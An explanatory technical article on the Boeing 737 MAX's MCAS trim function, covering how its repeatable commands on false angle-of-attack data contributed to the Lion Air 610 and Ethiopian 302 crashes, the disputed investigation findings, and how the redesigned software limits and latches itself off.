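# Flight-control functions that limit their own interventions and hand control to the pilot

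## What do automatic flight-control functions do, and how can one run away?

An automatic flight-control function is a part of an aircraft's control system, now usually software, that moves a control surface without a command from the pilot. Some of these functions can act only a set number of times, or move a surface only by a set total amount, before they stop and leave control to the pilot. The best documented example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave it such limits after its repeated commands contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

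### Angle of attack, stall and trim

*Angle of Attack Awareness*, a leaflet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the angle of attack (AOA) as the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord, a straight line from leading edge to trailing edge. At small angles the air flows smoothly over the top of the wing. Past a critical angle the flow breaks up into eddies, lift falls, drag rises and the wing stalls. The aircraft may then shake, respond poorly to the controls and begin a descent the pilot cannot stop.

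The angle of attack is easy to confuse with how high the nose points. An aircraft with its nose 5 degrees above the horizon that is travelling along a path 10 degrees below it has an angle of attack of 15 degrees. The two angles are equal only in level flight. ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), an international training aid on loss of control, explains that a wing can therefore stall at any airspeed and in any attitude. Most airliners nevertheless have no angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit. Pilots rely on a warning they can feel or hear, often from a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as the aircraft nears a stall. The aircraft's computers receive the angle from small vanes on the sides of the fuselage that turn with the airflow.

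Pilots control pitch, the up-and-down angle of the nose, mainly with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal tail. Pulling the column tilts the elevator's trailing edge up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises. An aircraft flies hands-off only within a narrow range of speed, power and attitude. Outside that range, the pilot would have to push or pull the column constantly if the trim system didn't remove the force. On most jet transports, this system tilts the whole horizontal stabilizer, the large surface ahead of the elevator, according to *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots. A motor turns a jackscrew, a long threaded rod that moves the stabilizer's front edge up or down.

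When the stabilizer is in the wrong position, which is called mistrim, the pilot has to compensate with the elevator. In a rough model, the tail's effect on pitch is $a s + b e$, where $s$ is the angle of the stabilizer and $e$ that of the elevator. At a given speed and loading, the aircraft holds its attitude only if this sum has one particular value, so if the stabilizer moves by $\Delta s$, the pilot has to move the elevator by $-(a/b)\,\Delta s$. Tilting the stabilizer tilts the whole tail, including the elevator, so $a$ is larger than $b$ and each degree of mistrim takes more than a degree of elevator to correct. If the pilot needs more deflection than the elevator's stop allows, pulling harder will not hold the nose up, and the pilot may run out of strength well before reaching the stop.

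Airline instructors can demonstrate the effect in a simulator. The upset-recovery syllabus distributed by the Flight Safety Foundation (2016) includes an exercise in which trainees change pitch with the stabilizer trim alone. The stabilizer moves slowly, so the pitch changes slowly, but a large movement can produce considerable column forces. At very low or very high speed, the elevator may not be strong enough to return the aircraft to stable flight.

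### Autopilot and stability augmentation

Two kinds of automatic function can move the stabilizer. An autopilot moves the controls to hold an altitude or heading, or follow a navigation signal, that the pilot has chosen, until it disengages or the pilot disengages it. A stability augmentation function works while the pilot flies by hand, without the pilot switching it on. It adds movements of its own so that the aircraft feels and responds as the rules require.

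A handover is the passing of a control task from an automatic function to the pilot, and the size of that task depends on the function. When an autopilot disconnects, the pilot must take over flying the aircraft. The pilot is already flying by hand when an augmentation function stops, and only has to start managing pitch and trim without its help. The pilot may not notice this second kind of handover unless a light or a sound announces it.

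The 737 had an augmentation function of this sort, the Speed Trim System, before the MAX. The FAA (2020), in its review before the MAX returned to service, describes the system on both the MAX and its predecessor, the 737 NG. In manual flight, it moves the stabilizer when the speed drifts from the trimmed value. If the aircraft slows, the system trims nose-down, which tends to restore the speed, and a pilot who wants to stay slow has to pull back on the column. The trim wheels beside the pilots' seats turn whenever the stabilizer moves. Because 737 pilots see the wheels turn without their command in ordinary flight, most often during takeoff and climb, movement alone is a poor sign of a malfunction.

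### Why the 737 MAX has MCAS

Boeing added MCAS to the Speed Trim System for the MAX. The MAX's engines are larger and more powerful than the NG's, and because of their size they sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack, engine housings in that position produce some lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which helps push the nose up. Without MCAS, a pilot pulling toward a stall would feel the column become lighter than the regulations allow. According to the FAA, this effect occurs in small areas of the flight envelope where airliners do not normally fly, such as the approach to a stall and tight turns at high g-force, but the rules still apply there. Having to pull harder as the stall gets closer gives the pilot a cue and makes an accidental stall less likely.

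MCAS restores the force by trimming the stabilizer nose-down. According to *737 Updates*, Boeing's public account of the changes to the aircraft, it activates only when the angle of attack is approaching a higher-than-normal value, the pilot is flying manually, and the flaps are up. The stabilizer then moves at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed, one command can reach 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds. At higher speed, the command is smaller because the same movement has more effect. When the angle of attack has fallen, MCAS moves the stabilizer back.

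Boeing expects that most crews will never encounter a situation that activates MCAS. But the FAA says the 737 MAX would not comply with the handling rules without MCAS or something comparable, so Boeing could not simply remove the function when it proved dangerous.

### Three kinds of failure

An automatic function can fail by acting when it should not, by repeating or continuing an action after it should have stopped, or by not acting when the aircraft needs it to. For example, MCAS might make an unneeded intervention (one complete automatic action, here one nose-down movement of the stabilizer) during a normal climb, with the wing nowhere near a stall. If MCAS did not act near a real stall, the control column would feel too light to the pilot.

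A runaway can be a repeated movement as well as a continuous one. The original MCAS could trim nose-down, stop, and then trim nose-down again five seconds after the pilot had trimmed back. After the accidents, Boeing rewrote the condition at the start of its runaway stabilizer checklist, which now covers uncommanded movement that either continues or does not suit the flight conditions.

A runaway can begin with a sensor that supplies a false value to sound logic, with logic that allows repetition its designers did not foresee, or with faulty hardware. While reviewing the MAX, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely remote failure inside the flight control computer that could drive the stabilizer and needed a timely response from the pilots. A cap written into one function's logic limits only that logic's commands, so it would not necessarily stop a damaged circuit from driving the stabilizer.

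The remedies for these failures conflict, because a tighter limit on what a function may do before it stops reduces the harm it can do by mistake but makes it more likely to be unavailable when the danger is real.

### Valid but erroneous data

The most troublesome false value for a function like MCAS is one that appears valid. On the 737 MAX, the signal from each AOA vane goes to an air data unit, which sends the angle to the flight control computers with a label marking it as valid. The unit monitors the electrical circuit and stops labelling the data as valid if a wire breaks or shorts, so the computers do not use the data. But a vane bent by a bird or a ground vehicle still sends a normal electrical signal. So does a sensor that a repair shop has calibrated wrongly, as happened with the one on the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia. The FAA calls wrong values that are still labelled as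 valid "valid erroneous" data.

False sensor data can make a helpful function run away by breaking its feedback loop. In a real approach to the stall, the angle of attack rises and MCAS trims nose-down. The nose then tends to drop, which lowers the angle of attack and removes the reason for trimming. If a vane has jammed at a high reading, trimming doesn't lower the reading, so the function still has a reason to trim. A miscalibrated vane still turns with the airflow but adds a constant error. Its reading falls when the nose drops, but whether it falls far enough to stop the function depends on the size of the error. Detecting either fault requires comparing the reading with another sensor's or with what the aircraft is actually doing, because the electrical signal alone is not enough.

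### What a self-limiting function is

A self-limiting function is an automatic function whose own logic limits the size of each intervention, the number of interventions or their total size, and stops the function when it reaches that limit. Its authority is the greatest movement it may command, in one intervention or in total. A pilot's cutout switch or a mechanical stop on the control surface does not make a function self-limiting, because the function's own logic would still let it command more movement.

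A function that is said to "switch itself off" may do one of two things. It may be blocked until a reset condition is met, after which it has its full allowance again, or it may latch off with no automatic return, usually for the rest of the flight. The redesigned MCAS can do both. After one intervention, it is blocked until the measured angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. It latches off until the aircraft has landed if the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differ too much or the stabilizer has moved too far from its starting position.

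Confusing blocking with latching leads to wrong expectations. Boeing tells the public that MCAS "will now only activate once". The FAA more exactly describes the limit as one activation per "sensed high-AOA event", and MCAS may activate again once the aircraft has returned to a low angle of attack. A function that is blocked until a reset condition is met remains available for a second real emergency, but a fault that happens to meet that condition will also release it. Latching prevents this but removes the protection for the rest of the flight. The logic counts events in the sensor's readings, so a faulty vane can produce a "sensed" event even when the aircraft's actual angle of attack is not high.

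### Hazard classes

How much protection a function needs depends on how bad its failure would be. Certification engineers sort failures into classes by their effect, and each class has a permitted frequency. The current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets these values:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on the crew | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
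| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or function | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or function | Significantly more work, or conditions that make the crew less efficient | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin or function | Distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million or less |
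| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft, with multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

Moving a failure up or down one class changes the reliability the design must have by a factor of 100. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours altogether. At the permitted limits, a major failure could happen about 900 times in that time and a hazardous one about nine times. A catastrophic failure would have roughly a one in eleven chance of happening even once.

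The FAA also requires that no single failure, such as a bent vane, be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Its guidance lists eleven design principles for meeting these requirements, including backup systems, warnings to the crew, and "designed failure effect limits", which restrict the harm a failure can do. A cap on the movement a function can command fits this last description well. The agency adds that one principle alone is seldom adequate and that a safe design usually combines two or more.

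The class also depends on what the engineers assume about the pilots. When Boeing assessed MCAS, years before the 2024 guidance, it rated an uncommanded activation as major. It reasoned that the crew could counter the movement with the elevator alone, according to a summary of the Indonesian findings by AirInsight, an aviation trade publication. Because the rating was below hazardous, MCAS did not undergo a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed its design flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), which covered the same investigation. Boeing's reasoning is plausible for one movement of limited size, but the rating depended on the assumption that MCAS would not keep acting. Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of where it already stood, and the FAA found that after several commands the crews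 could not counter the mistrim with the elevator alone.

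## How did a function that could repeat itself defeat two crews?

The original MCAS could act repeatedly on the same false reading because each time a pilot used the trim switch to undo a movement, this also allowed MCAS to make another.

### The original logic

The fullest description of the logic is in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the Lion Air crash. The MAX has two flight control computers, but only one of them, the master, runs MCAS on any given flight. The left computer is the master when the aircraft powers up, and the role then alternates from flight to flight. Each computer received the angle of attack from the vane on its own side, so one vane was enough to activate MCAS. The sequence ran as follows:

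1. In manual flight with the flaps up, the master computer received an angle of attack above a threshold. The threshold depended on the Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.
2. MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. A full low-speed command (2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second) took about nine seconds, and the limit at high speed was 0.65 degrees.
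3. If the angle of attack fell below a lower threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back and reset itself.
4. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, the command stopped. Releasing the switch also reset MCAS.
5. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS issued a new command, with a size that again depended on the angle of attack and Mach number at that moment.

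The cockpit scale for the stabilizer runs from 0 units (fully nose-down) to about 17, with each unit equal to one degree. Lion Air 610 was at about 6 units when its first MCAS command began. Since MCAS did not account for the stabilizer's position, three full, uncorrected commands would have been more than enough to reach the nose-down stop.

In 2012 Boeing's engineers assessed MCAS with a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees, which takes a little over two seconds. In March 2016 they raised the low-speed maximum to 2.5 degrees to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a low-speed stall.

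On all 737 models, pulling the column back normally stops any nose-down movement of the stabilizer, because switches connected to the column interrupt the nose-down signal. MCAS has to trim nose-down while the pilot is pulling, so Boeing also disabled this protection in the first officer's switch module while MCAS was active. On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back within two seconds of the first MCAS command, but the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds.

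### Why resisting MCAS re-armed it

The designers made the trim switch a reset condition on the expectation that pilots would trim the aircraft all the way back to neutral. If they did, each new command would start from roughly the same place as the last, and the movements would not add up. But the logic did not check for this. According to the FAA, a trim input "of any duration" was enough, so a one-second press reset the function just as a full correction did.

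If the pilots had not used the trim switch, a reading that stayed high would have produced only one MCAS command. But they could hardly avoid using it. When investigators tried the fault in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018, they needed significant force to hold the column after one activation. After two full activations without any correction, one participant called the force "too heavy". Pilots naturally respond to a heavy column by trimming, and trimming with the switch re-armed MCAS.

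A pilot who cancelled each movement completely could keep the aircraft under control, but had to do so every few seconds. The investigators confirmed in the simulator that when the pilot corrected with only short presses, the mistrim built up until pulling on the column could no longer maintain altitude.

The pilots could stop the cycle by extending the flaps, engaging the autopilot if it would stay engaged, or cutting power to the trim motor with the cutout switches between the seats. Lion Air's pilots had no reason to connect the flaps or the autopilot with the problem, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals and the training.

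### The flight before the accident

The Lion Air aircraft had been losing the airspeed and altitude readings on the captain's display since 26 October 2018. Two days later, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack vane with one that read about 21 degrees too high.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had overhauled that vane a year earlier. Investigators found that one of the shop's measuring instruments had a "relative" setting, which subtracted a fixed offset from every reading. If a technician left this setting on, both of the vane's electrical outputs could end up with the same error, and the unit would still pass its final tests. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate. The company had reached a settlement with the agency but told the Los Angeles Times that it disagreed with the findings.

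The test after installation in Denpasar should have caught the error. When Boeing and US investigators fitted a vane with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees to another MAX, the same test exposed it. The Denpasar engineer did not record his test values, and KNKT established that the photographs he offered as evidence showed a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air 043, with 182 passengers. The stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. The crew also saw messages that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. All these warnings came from the same vane, which has one output to the stall warning and another to the unit that calculates airspeed and altitude, so a single fault looked like several.

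An AOA DISAGREE message would have pointed to the source. Boeing had intended the message as standard on every MAX, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen that option, but Lion Air had not.

The captain gave control to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instruments and concluded that his own display was wrong. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's review of recorder data from all three flights, the first nose-down command came after the flaps were up and lasted ten seconds. The first officer trimmed the nose back up, and the stabilizer moved nose-down again. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving.

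After three automatic movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. According to KNKT, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem. A few minutes later the captain restored the power, and the nose-down movements returned almost at once. He cut the power again, and the pilots trimmed by hand with the trim wheels for the rest of the flight.

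KNKT thought the captain may have identified the problem more quickly because he had discussed the replaced vane with the engineer before departure. The next crew did not have his experience to draw on. In the aircraft's log he recorded the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. He or the first officer had returned the switches to normal after landing. The mechanics in Jakarta flushed pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft.

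The captain told the airline's safety department that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The department acknowledged his message at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta at 06:20 local time on 29 October with 189 people on board. The two vanes still disagreed by about 21 degrees, and the stick shaker started as the nose lifted. The flaps came fully up two minutes later, and a ten-second command moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back for five seconds and asked for the flaps again.

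MCAS could not act with the flaps out. Investigators told crews in the simulator to leave the flaps in the takeoff position, and those crews completed their checklists and returned to Jakarta without significant trouble. The pilots of Lion Air 610 had stopped MCAS this way without knowing it. At 06:25 they retracted the flaps, and MCAS started again. The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of retracting them.

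In the remaining six and a half minutes, the flight recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain was flying for the first 21 commands. At one point MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.2 units to 4.7, and he trimmed for a total of eight seconds to bring it to 6.3. He had to trim for longer because the pilots' electric trim is slower with the flaps up, while MCAS used the higher rate. KNKT found that he could control the altitude as long as he kept the stabilizer above 5 units.

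He did not tell the first officer how much trimming this took. The first officer was searching for, and then reading, a checklist for unreliable airspeed, while air traffic control issued eight changes of heading. At 06:30:48 the captain asked him to take over. KNKT's reconstruction of the last minute is as follows:

| Local time | Nose-down command | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
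|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds, from 5.4 units | 1 second | 3.5 units | Not given |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 06:31:53 | Until the recording ended a second later | None | Near zero | Not given |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds in that minute, and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. Each of his presses reset MCAS but was too short to undo its trim. His pull on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds (about 46 kg). US certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a sustained one. By then the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

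KNKT linked the first officer's short corrections to his training record, which contained several remarks about difficulty in handling aircraft. It also considered the captain's silence significant, but noted that Lion Air's procedures did not require him to describe the state of the aircraft when handing over control. When the first officer took over, nobody had told him that the aircraft needed a long correction every 15 seconds.

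### Ethiopian 302

The crew of Ethiopian 302 had information that the first crew had lacked. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that required pilots to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure if they met these conditions. The Ethiopian crew carried out at least the central step of that procedure, but the aircraft still crashed.

The flight left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both vanes read normally during the takeoff run. Shortly after liftoff, the left reading rose rapidly to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one, and the captain's stick shaker started. After the flaps came up, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds. The captain began to trim back about three seconds after it stopped but undid only part of the movement.

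Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, a second command began. He fully reversed it, according to the NTSB, but some of the mistrim from the first command remained. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them. KNKT, summarizing the preliminary Ethiopian findings, counted four automatic commands but only three stabilizer movements. One command probably came while the motor had no power.

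The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots could then correct the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheels by hand, which did not work, according to the preliminary findings. They had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, two very short nose-up inputs moved the stabilizer, which means the power was back on. The inputs were too brief to relieve much of the load, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed down again. The nose dropped, and all 157 people on board died.

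The captain of Lion Air 043 had also restored the power and seen MCAS start again. But his aircraft was at about 17,000 feet, he had time to cut the power a second time, and he could still trim by hand. The cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer further but did not correct the existing mistrim, so they fully solved the problem only for a crew that had first trimmed the aircraft back or could still turn the trim wheels.

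### The official findings and the dispute

KNKT, the Indonesian investigation agency, identified nine contributing factors. The first was that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react had proved wrong, although they were consistent with the guidance of the time. KNKT also considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and faulted the vane's repair and installation, the incomplete log entry after Lion Air 043 and the coordination between the pilots on the last flight. Its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told the Indonesian news agency Antara that the accident might not have happened if any one of the nine had been avoided.

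The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reached a much narrower conclusion in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Its statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, cites repetitive, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack signal and does not mention the crew.

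The US and French accident agencies had taken part in the investigation, and both objected publicly. The NTSB (2022) took what it called the "unusual step" of publishing its comments on the draft after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. It accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. The French agency, the BEA, also published comments. Key.Aero reported that both agencies questioned the findings and suggested amendments and additions.

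The Ethiopian bureau blamed the vane's failure on electrical problems in the aircraft. In a second set of comments, the NTSB (2023) rejected this and concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane and broken it off. The original MCAS would have responded the same way to either fault, since it acted on any high reading labelled valid. The cause matters more for prevention, because an electrical fault would suggest a problem with how this aircraft was built, while a bird can break a vane on any airliner.

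The recorder data partly support the NTSB's view of the crew's role. If the captain had trimmed fully before the pilots cut off the motor, they would not have had to hold that load by hand. But the NTSB had found in 2019 that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed, and that the many simultaneous alerts did not prompt either accident crew to start the runaway procedure immediately. A recovery that was possible in theory was therefore a poor basis for calling the design safe.

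The same evidence is a reason to examine the crew's actions more closely than the Ethiopian bureau did. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta Air Lines and Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that ignoring the other contributing factors meant missing important safety lessons. One of those lessons is why the pilots used the correct switches while the aircraft was still out of trim.

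## How does the redesigned function limit itself?

Boeing kept the purpose of MCAS and its normal activation thresholds, but rewrote the rules for starting, continuing and restarting it. In the new software, MCAS can issue another command only after the measured angle of attack falls, and pressing the trim switch no longer allows one. Boeing also added monitors that compare sensors, stabilizer positions and computers. Two of these monitors can switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight.

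### One event, step by step

The logic that the FAA describes amounts to seven states:

1. Inactive. The flaps are out or the autopilot is flying, and MCAS issues no commands.
2. Ready. The flaps are up, the pilot is flying by hand, and the measured angle of attack is below the threshold for the current Mach number.
3. Commanding. The angle rises through the threshold. MCAS trims nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, up to an allowance that depends on the Mach number and never exceeds 2.5 degrees.
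4. Paused. The pilot presses the electric trim switch, and MCAS stops trimming. After the pilot releases the switch, MCAS continues only if the angle is still high and still increasing, and only for the unused part of its allowance.
5. Blocked. MCAS has used up its allowance and cannot trim nose-down again, however often the pilot presses the switch.
6. Returning. The angle has fallen, and MCAS trims nose-up to a reference position.
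7. Reset. The angle has fallen far enough below the threshold. MCAS has its full allowance again and goes back to state 2.

MCAS can reach state 3 only through state 2. The measured angle has to rise through the threshold after the flaps are up, so MCAS issues no command if the angle is already above the threshold when they come up. The rule may be looser when the autopilot disconnects, since the same FAA review mentions MCAS activating when this happens close to a stall.

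The allowance comes from a table in the software, which Boeing extended from Mach 0.2 down to Mach 0.15. The extension improves how column force builds up in a slow approach to the stall. An airliner can stall at such low speeds only when it is very light and at low altitude. Pilots cannot safely test those conditions in flight, so the evidence for the extension comes from analysis.

The reference position in state 6 depends on the pilot's trim inputs. Suppose the stabilizer is at 6 units in slow flight and MCAS has the full 2.5 degrees available. MCAS trims down 1.5 degrees, to 4.5 units, and the pilot then trims up one degree, to 5.5. If the angle is still rising when the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may trim down again by at most the one degree it has left. If it uses 0.6 degrees, the stabilizer reaches 4.9 units. When the angle falls, MCAS reverses only the 0.6 degrees it has added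 since the pilot's last input, which returns the stabilizer to the pilot's setting of 5.5 units.

Boeing also dealt with an interruption during the return. A pilot recovering from a high angle of attack pushes the column forward, and a switch connected to the column then stops any nose-up trim. The new software tracks the lost time and finishes the return when the column no longer blocks it.

The pilot can stop a nose-down MCAS command with the trim switch, but still not by pulling the column back. Two people asked for the column switches used on earlier 737s, but the FAA declined in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the rule that made the new software compulsory, because MCAS could not work with those switches. This limit on the column applies only during the command, which lasts about nine seconds at most.

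### Why "works once and switches off" is wrong

The redesigned MCAS can activate more than once in a flight, although it is often described as working once and then switching off. After a command, it is blocked only temporarily. An aircraft that came close to a stall three times in one flight, and recovered fully each time, could receive three commands. Two commenters on the draft rule thought MCAS would work only once and worried that it would be unavailable if the aircraft needed it again later in the flight. The FAA replied that this did not describe the new MCAS.

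The protections differ in what they do to MCAS and in what they show the pilots:

| Protection | Trigger | Effect on MCAS | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command per event | MCAS has used its allowance | Blocks it until the measured angle falls well below the threshold | No light |
| Pilot's trim switch | The pilot trims electrically | Pauses it until release | The trim wheels turning |
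| Middle-value selection | Runs whenever both sensor signals are valid | Filters the reading without stopping MCAS | Nothing |
| Sensor comparison | The two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, with the flaps up | Latches it off | Master Caution, FLT CONT and SPEED TRIM FAIL lights |
| Maximum command limit | The stabilizer is too far from its position at the first activation | Latches it off | The same three lights |
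| Cross-computer trim monitor | The computers' trim commands disagree for a net total of one second | Shuts off the faulty computer's commands and gives MCAS to the other | SPEED TRIM FAIL at a check before descent, and a light after landing |

### Comparing the two vanes

Both flight control computers now receive the readings of both vanes. If two valid readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers latch off MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System. The FAA does not give the length of this delay. The computers start comparing the readings only after the flaps have come up.

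Boeing chose the 5.5-degree threshold to allow for mechanical and electrical tolerances in the sensors and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller threshold would make MCAS latch off when nothing was wrong. However, a vane can be wrong by up to 5.5 degrees without tripping the monitor.

A second step deals with the errors that remain. The software takes the left reading $L$, the right reading $R$ and its own previous result, and uses whichever of the three lies in the middle:

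$$m_t = \operatorname{median}(L_t, R_t, m_{t-1})$$

The "previous result" starts at zero. Boeing added this middle-value selection mainly to handle a vane whose reading swings back and forth. If one vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the other swings between 1 and 7, the result settles at 4.

One commenter feared that the selector could oscillate or drift away from the true value. Its output cannot drift away from both vanes' readings, because the middle of the three numbers always lies between the two current readings. The FAA also tested the software with an oscillating signal and found neither problem.

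The selector treats high and low errors differently. In the following example, the right vane is correct and the left one reads 5 degrees too high, which is within the monitor's tolerance:

| Actual angle and right vane | Left vane | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 7° | 0° | 2° |
| 6° | 11° | 2° | 6° |
| 10° | 15° | 6° | 10° |
| 6° | 11° | 10° | 10° |
| 2° | 7° | 10° | 7° |

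While the angle of attack rises, the selector's output follows the lower vane, so one vane that reads too high does not make MCAS act early. While the angle falls, the output lags and then follows the higher vane, which delays the reset and keeps MCAS blocked for longer. A vane that reads too low makes MCAS start up to 5.5 degrees late. The selector reduces unwanted commands but also reduces the help MCAS gives in a real approach to the stall. The FAA tested vanes with differences of up to 5.5 degrees and found the result acceptable.

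Neither step can detect an error that both vanes share. If both read 15 degrees too high, they agree, and the selector passes on the false value. The one-command rule then has to limit the effect of the error.

### A limit on where the stabilizer can go

Unlike the original MCAS, the new software records the stabilizer's position at the first activation and compares it with the current position. If the difference reaches a limit, MCAS and Speed Trim latch off. Boeing chose the limit so that the pilots could still hold level flight and manoeuvre with the column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not publish the value.

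This protection is needed because MCAS commands can still add up if the pilot makes short trim inputs, even though MCAS gets only one command per event and takes it back afterwards. Suppose the sensor comparison is not working and a faulty reading swings above and below the threshold. MCAS trims down 2.5 degrees, and the pilot presses the switch briefly and recovers 0.3 degrees. The reading then falls, but MCAS takes back only what it has commanded since the pilot's last input, which is nothing. The stabilizer stays 2.2 degrees below where it began. The next rise brings a second full command, which would leave the stabilizer 4.7 degrees below where it began if nothing stopped it.

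If the pilot had not touched the switch, MCAS would have undone its first command before making the second. A short press can therefore still leave the aircraft out of trim, as it did in the accidents, but now only if the reading also falls and rises again. The maximum command limit stops repeated commands from building up. The limit is based on the stabilizer's actual position, so a pilot who trims back far enough also moves the stabilizer away from it.

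The computer discards the recorded position after one continuous minute with the autopilot engaged or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the MCAS threshold, whichever comes first. It records a new one when MCAS next activates. These periods presumably give the autopilot or the pilot time to trim the aircraft properly, so that the new position is a sound starting point. If MCAS has already reached the limit, it remains latched off even after the computer discards the position.

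The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach this limit, because several other protections would have to fail or be unavailable first.

### When a computer is at fault

The rules described so far work only if the computer carries them out correctly. During certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator, testers imitated two very unlikely hardware failures in a computer's processor and memory. Both drove the stabilizer nose-down, and the FAA's certification office found the result unacceptable. Boeing then reclassified the failures as catastrophic, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), the report of a panel that reviewed the redesign separately from the certification office.

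Boeing's redesign makes each computer check the other. One computer controls the trim at any time while the other stands by. Both take in the same data, calculate what the trim command should be and compare the result with the commands that both are sending. A counter goes up while a command and the calculation disagree and down while they agree. When it reaches one second, the computer that found the fault takes over the Speed Trim System and has the other computer's trim commands shut off.

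At the rate MCAS uses, one second of false trim moves the stabilizer by about a quarter of a degree. Because the monitor counts in both directions, it can also catch an intermittent fault. If the counter runs equally fast both ways, a fault that repeatedly drives the trim for 0.3 seconds and stops for 0.1 trips the monitor after 1.8 seconds, whereas a timer that reset at every gap would never trip.

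The monitor compares the two computers' calculations, which by design use the same data. It therefore cannot detect a false vane reading, because both computers would derive the same wrong command from it. It also does not run during some automatic landings and go-arounds, or whenever two autopilot channels are working together.

When two computers check each other, the faulty one may shut off the working one. The FAA had airline crews fly this kind of failure in a simulator. In two of the scenarios, one with the autopilot engaged and one in manual flight, a computer sent a false trim command and also falsely tripped the monitor.

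Other changes address faults that the monitor might miss. When MCAS acts, the computer sends a signal that disables the column's protection against nose-down trim and selects the faster motor speed. If that signal came on during a runaway, the pilots could not stop the stabilizer by pulling back on the column. One half of the computer now blocks the signal unless the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, and mechanics have to test the signal every 6,000 flight hours. Boeing also rerouted stabilizer wiring in 12 areas of the aircraft, because the wires that arm the trim motor ran too close to those that control it. A short circuit could have joined both to a live wire and moved the stabilizer.

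### What the pilots see

When the sensor comparison or the maximum command limit latches MCAS off, the Master Caution lights come on in front of the pilots, along with a FLT CONT light that directs them to the flight controls. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light also comes on in the overhead panel. Pressing the Master Caution clears the Master Caution and FLT CONT lights, but SPEED TRIM FAIL stays on until the end of the flight. The computer also stores a message for the mechanics. The crew does not have to do anything immediately in response to the alert.

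The AOA DISAGREE message, now active on every MAX, comes from different software and appears only when the vane readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than ten seconds. If they differ by 7 degrees, MCAS latches off without that message, so the pilots learn that a function has failed but not that a vane is the cause.

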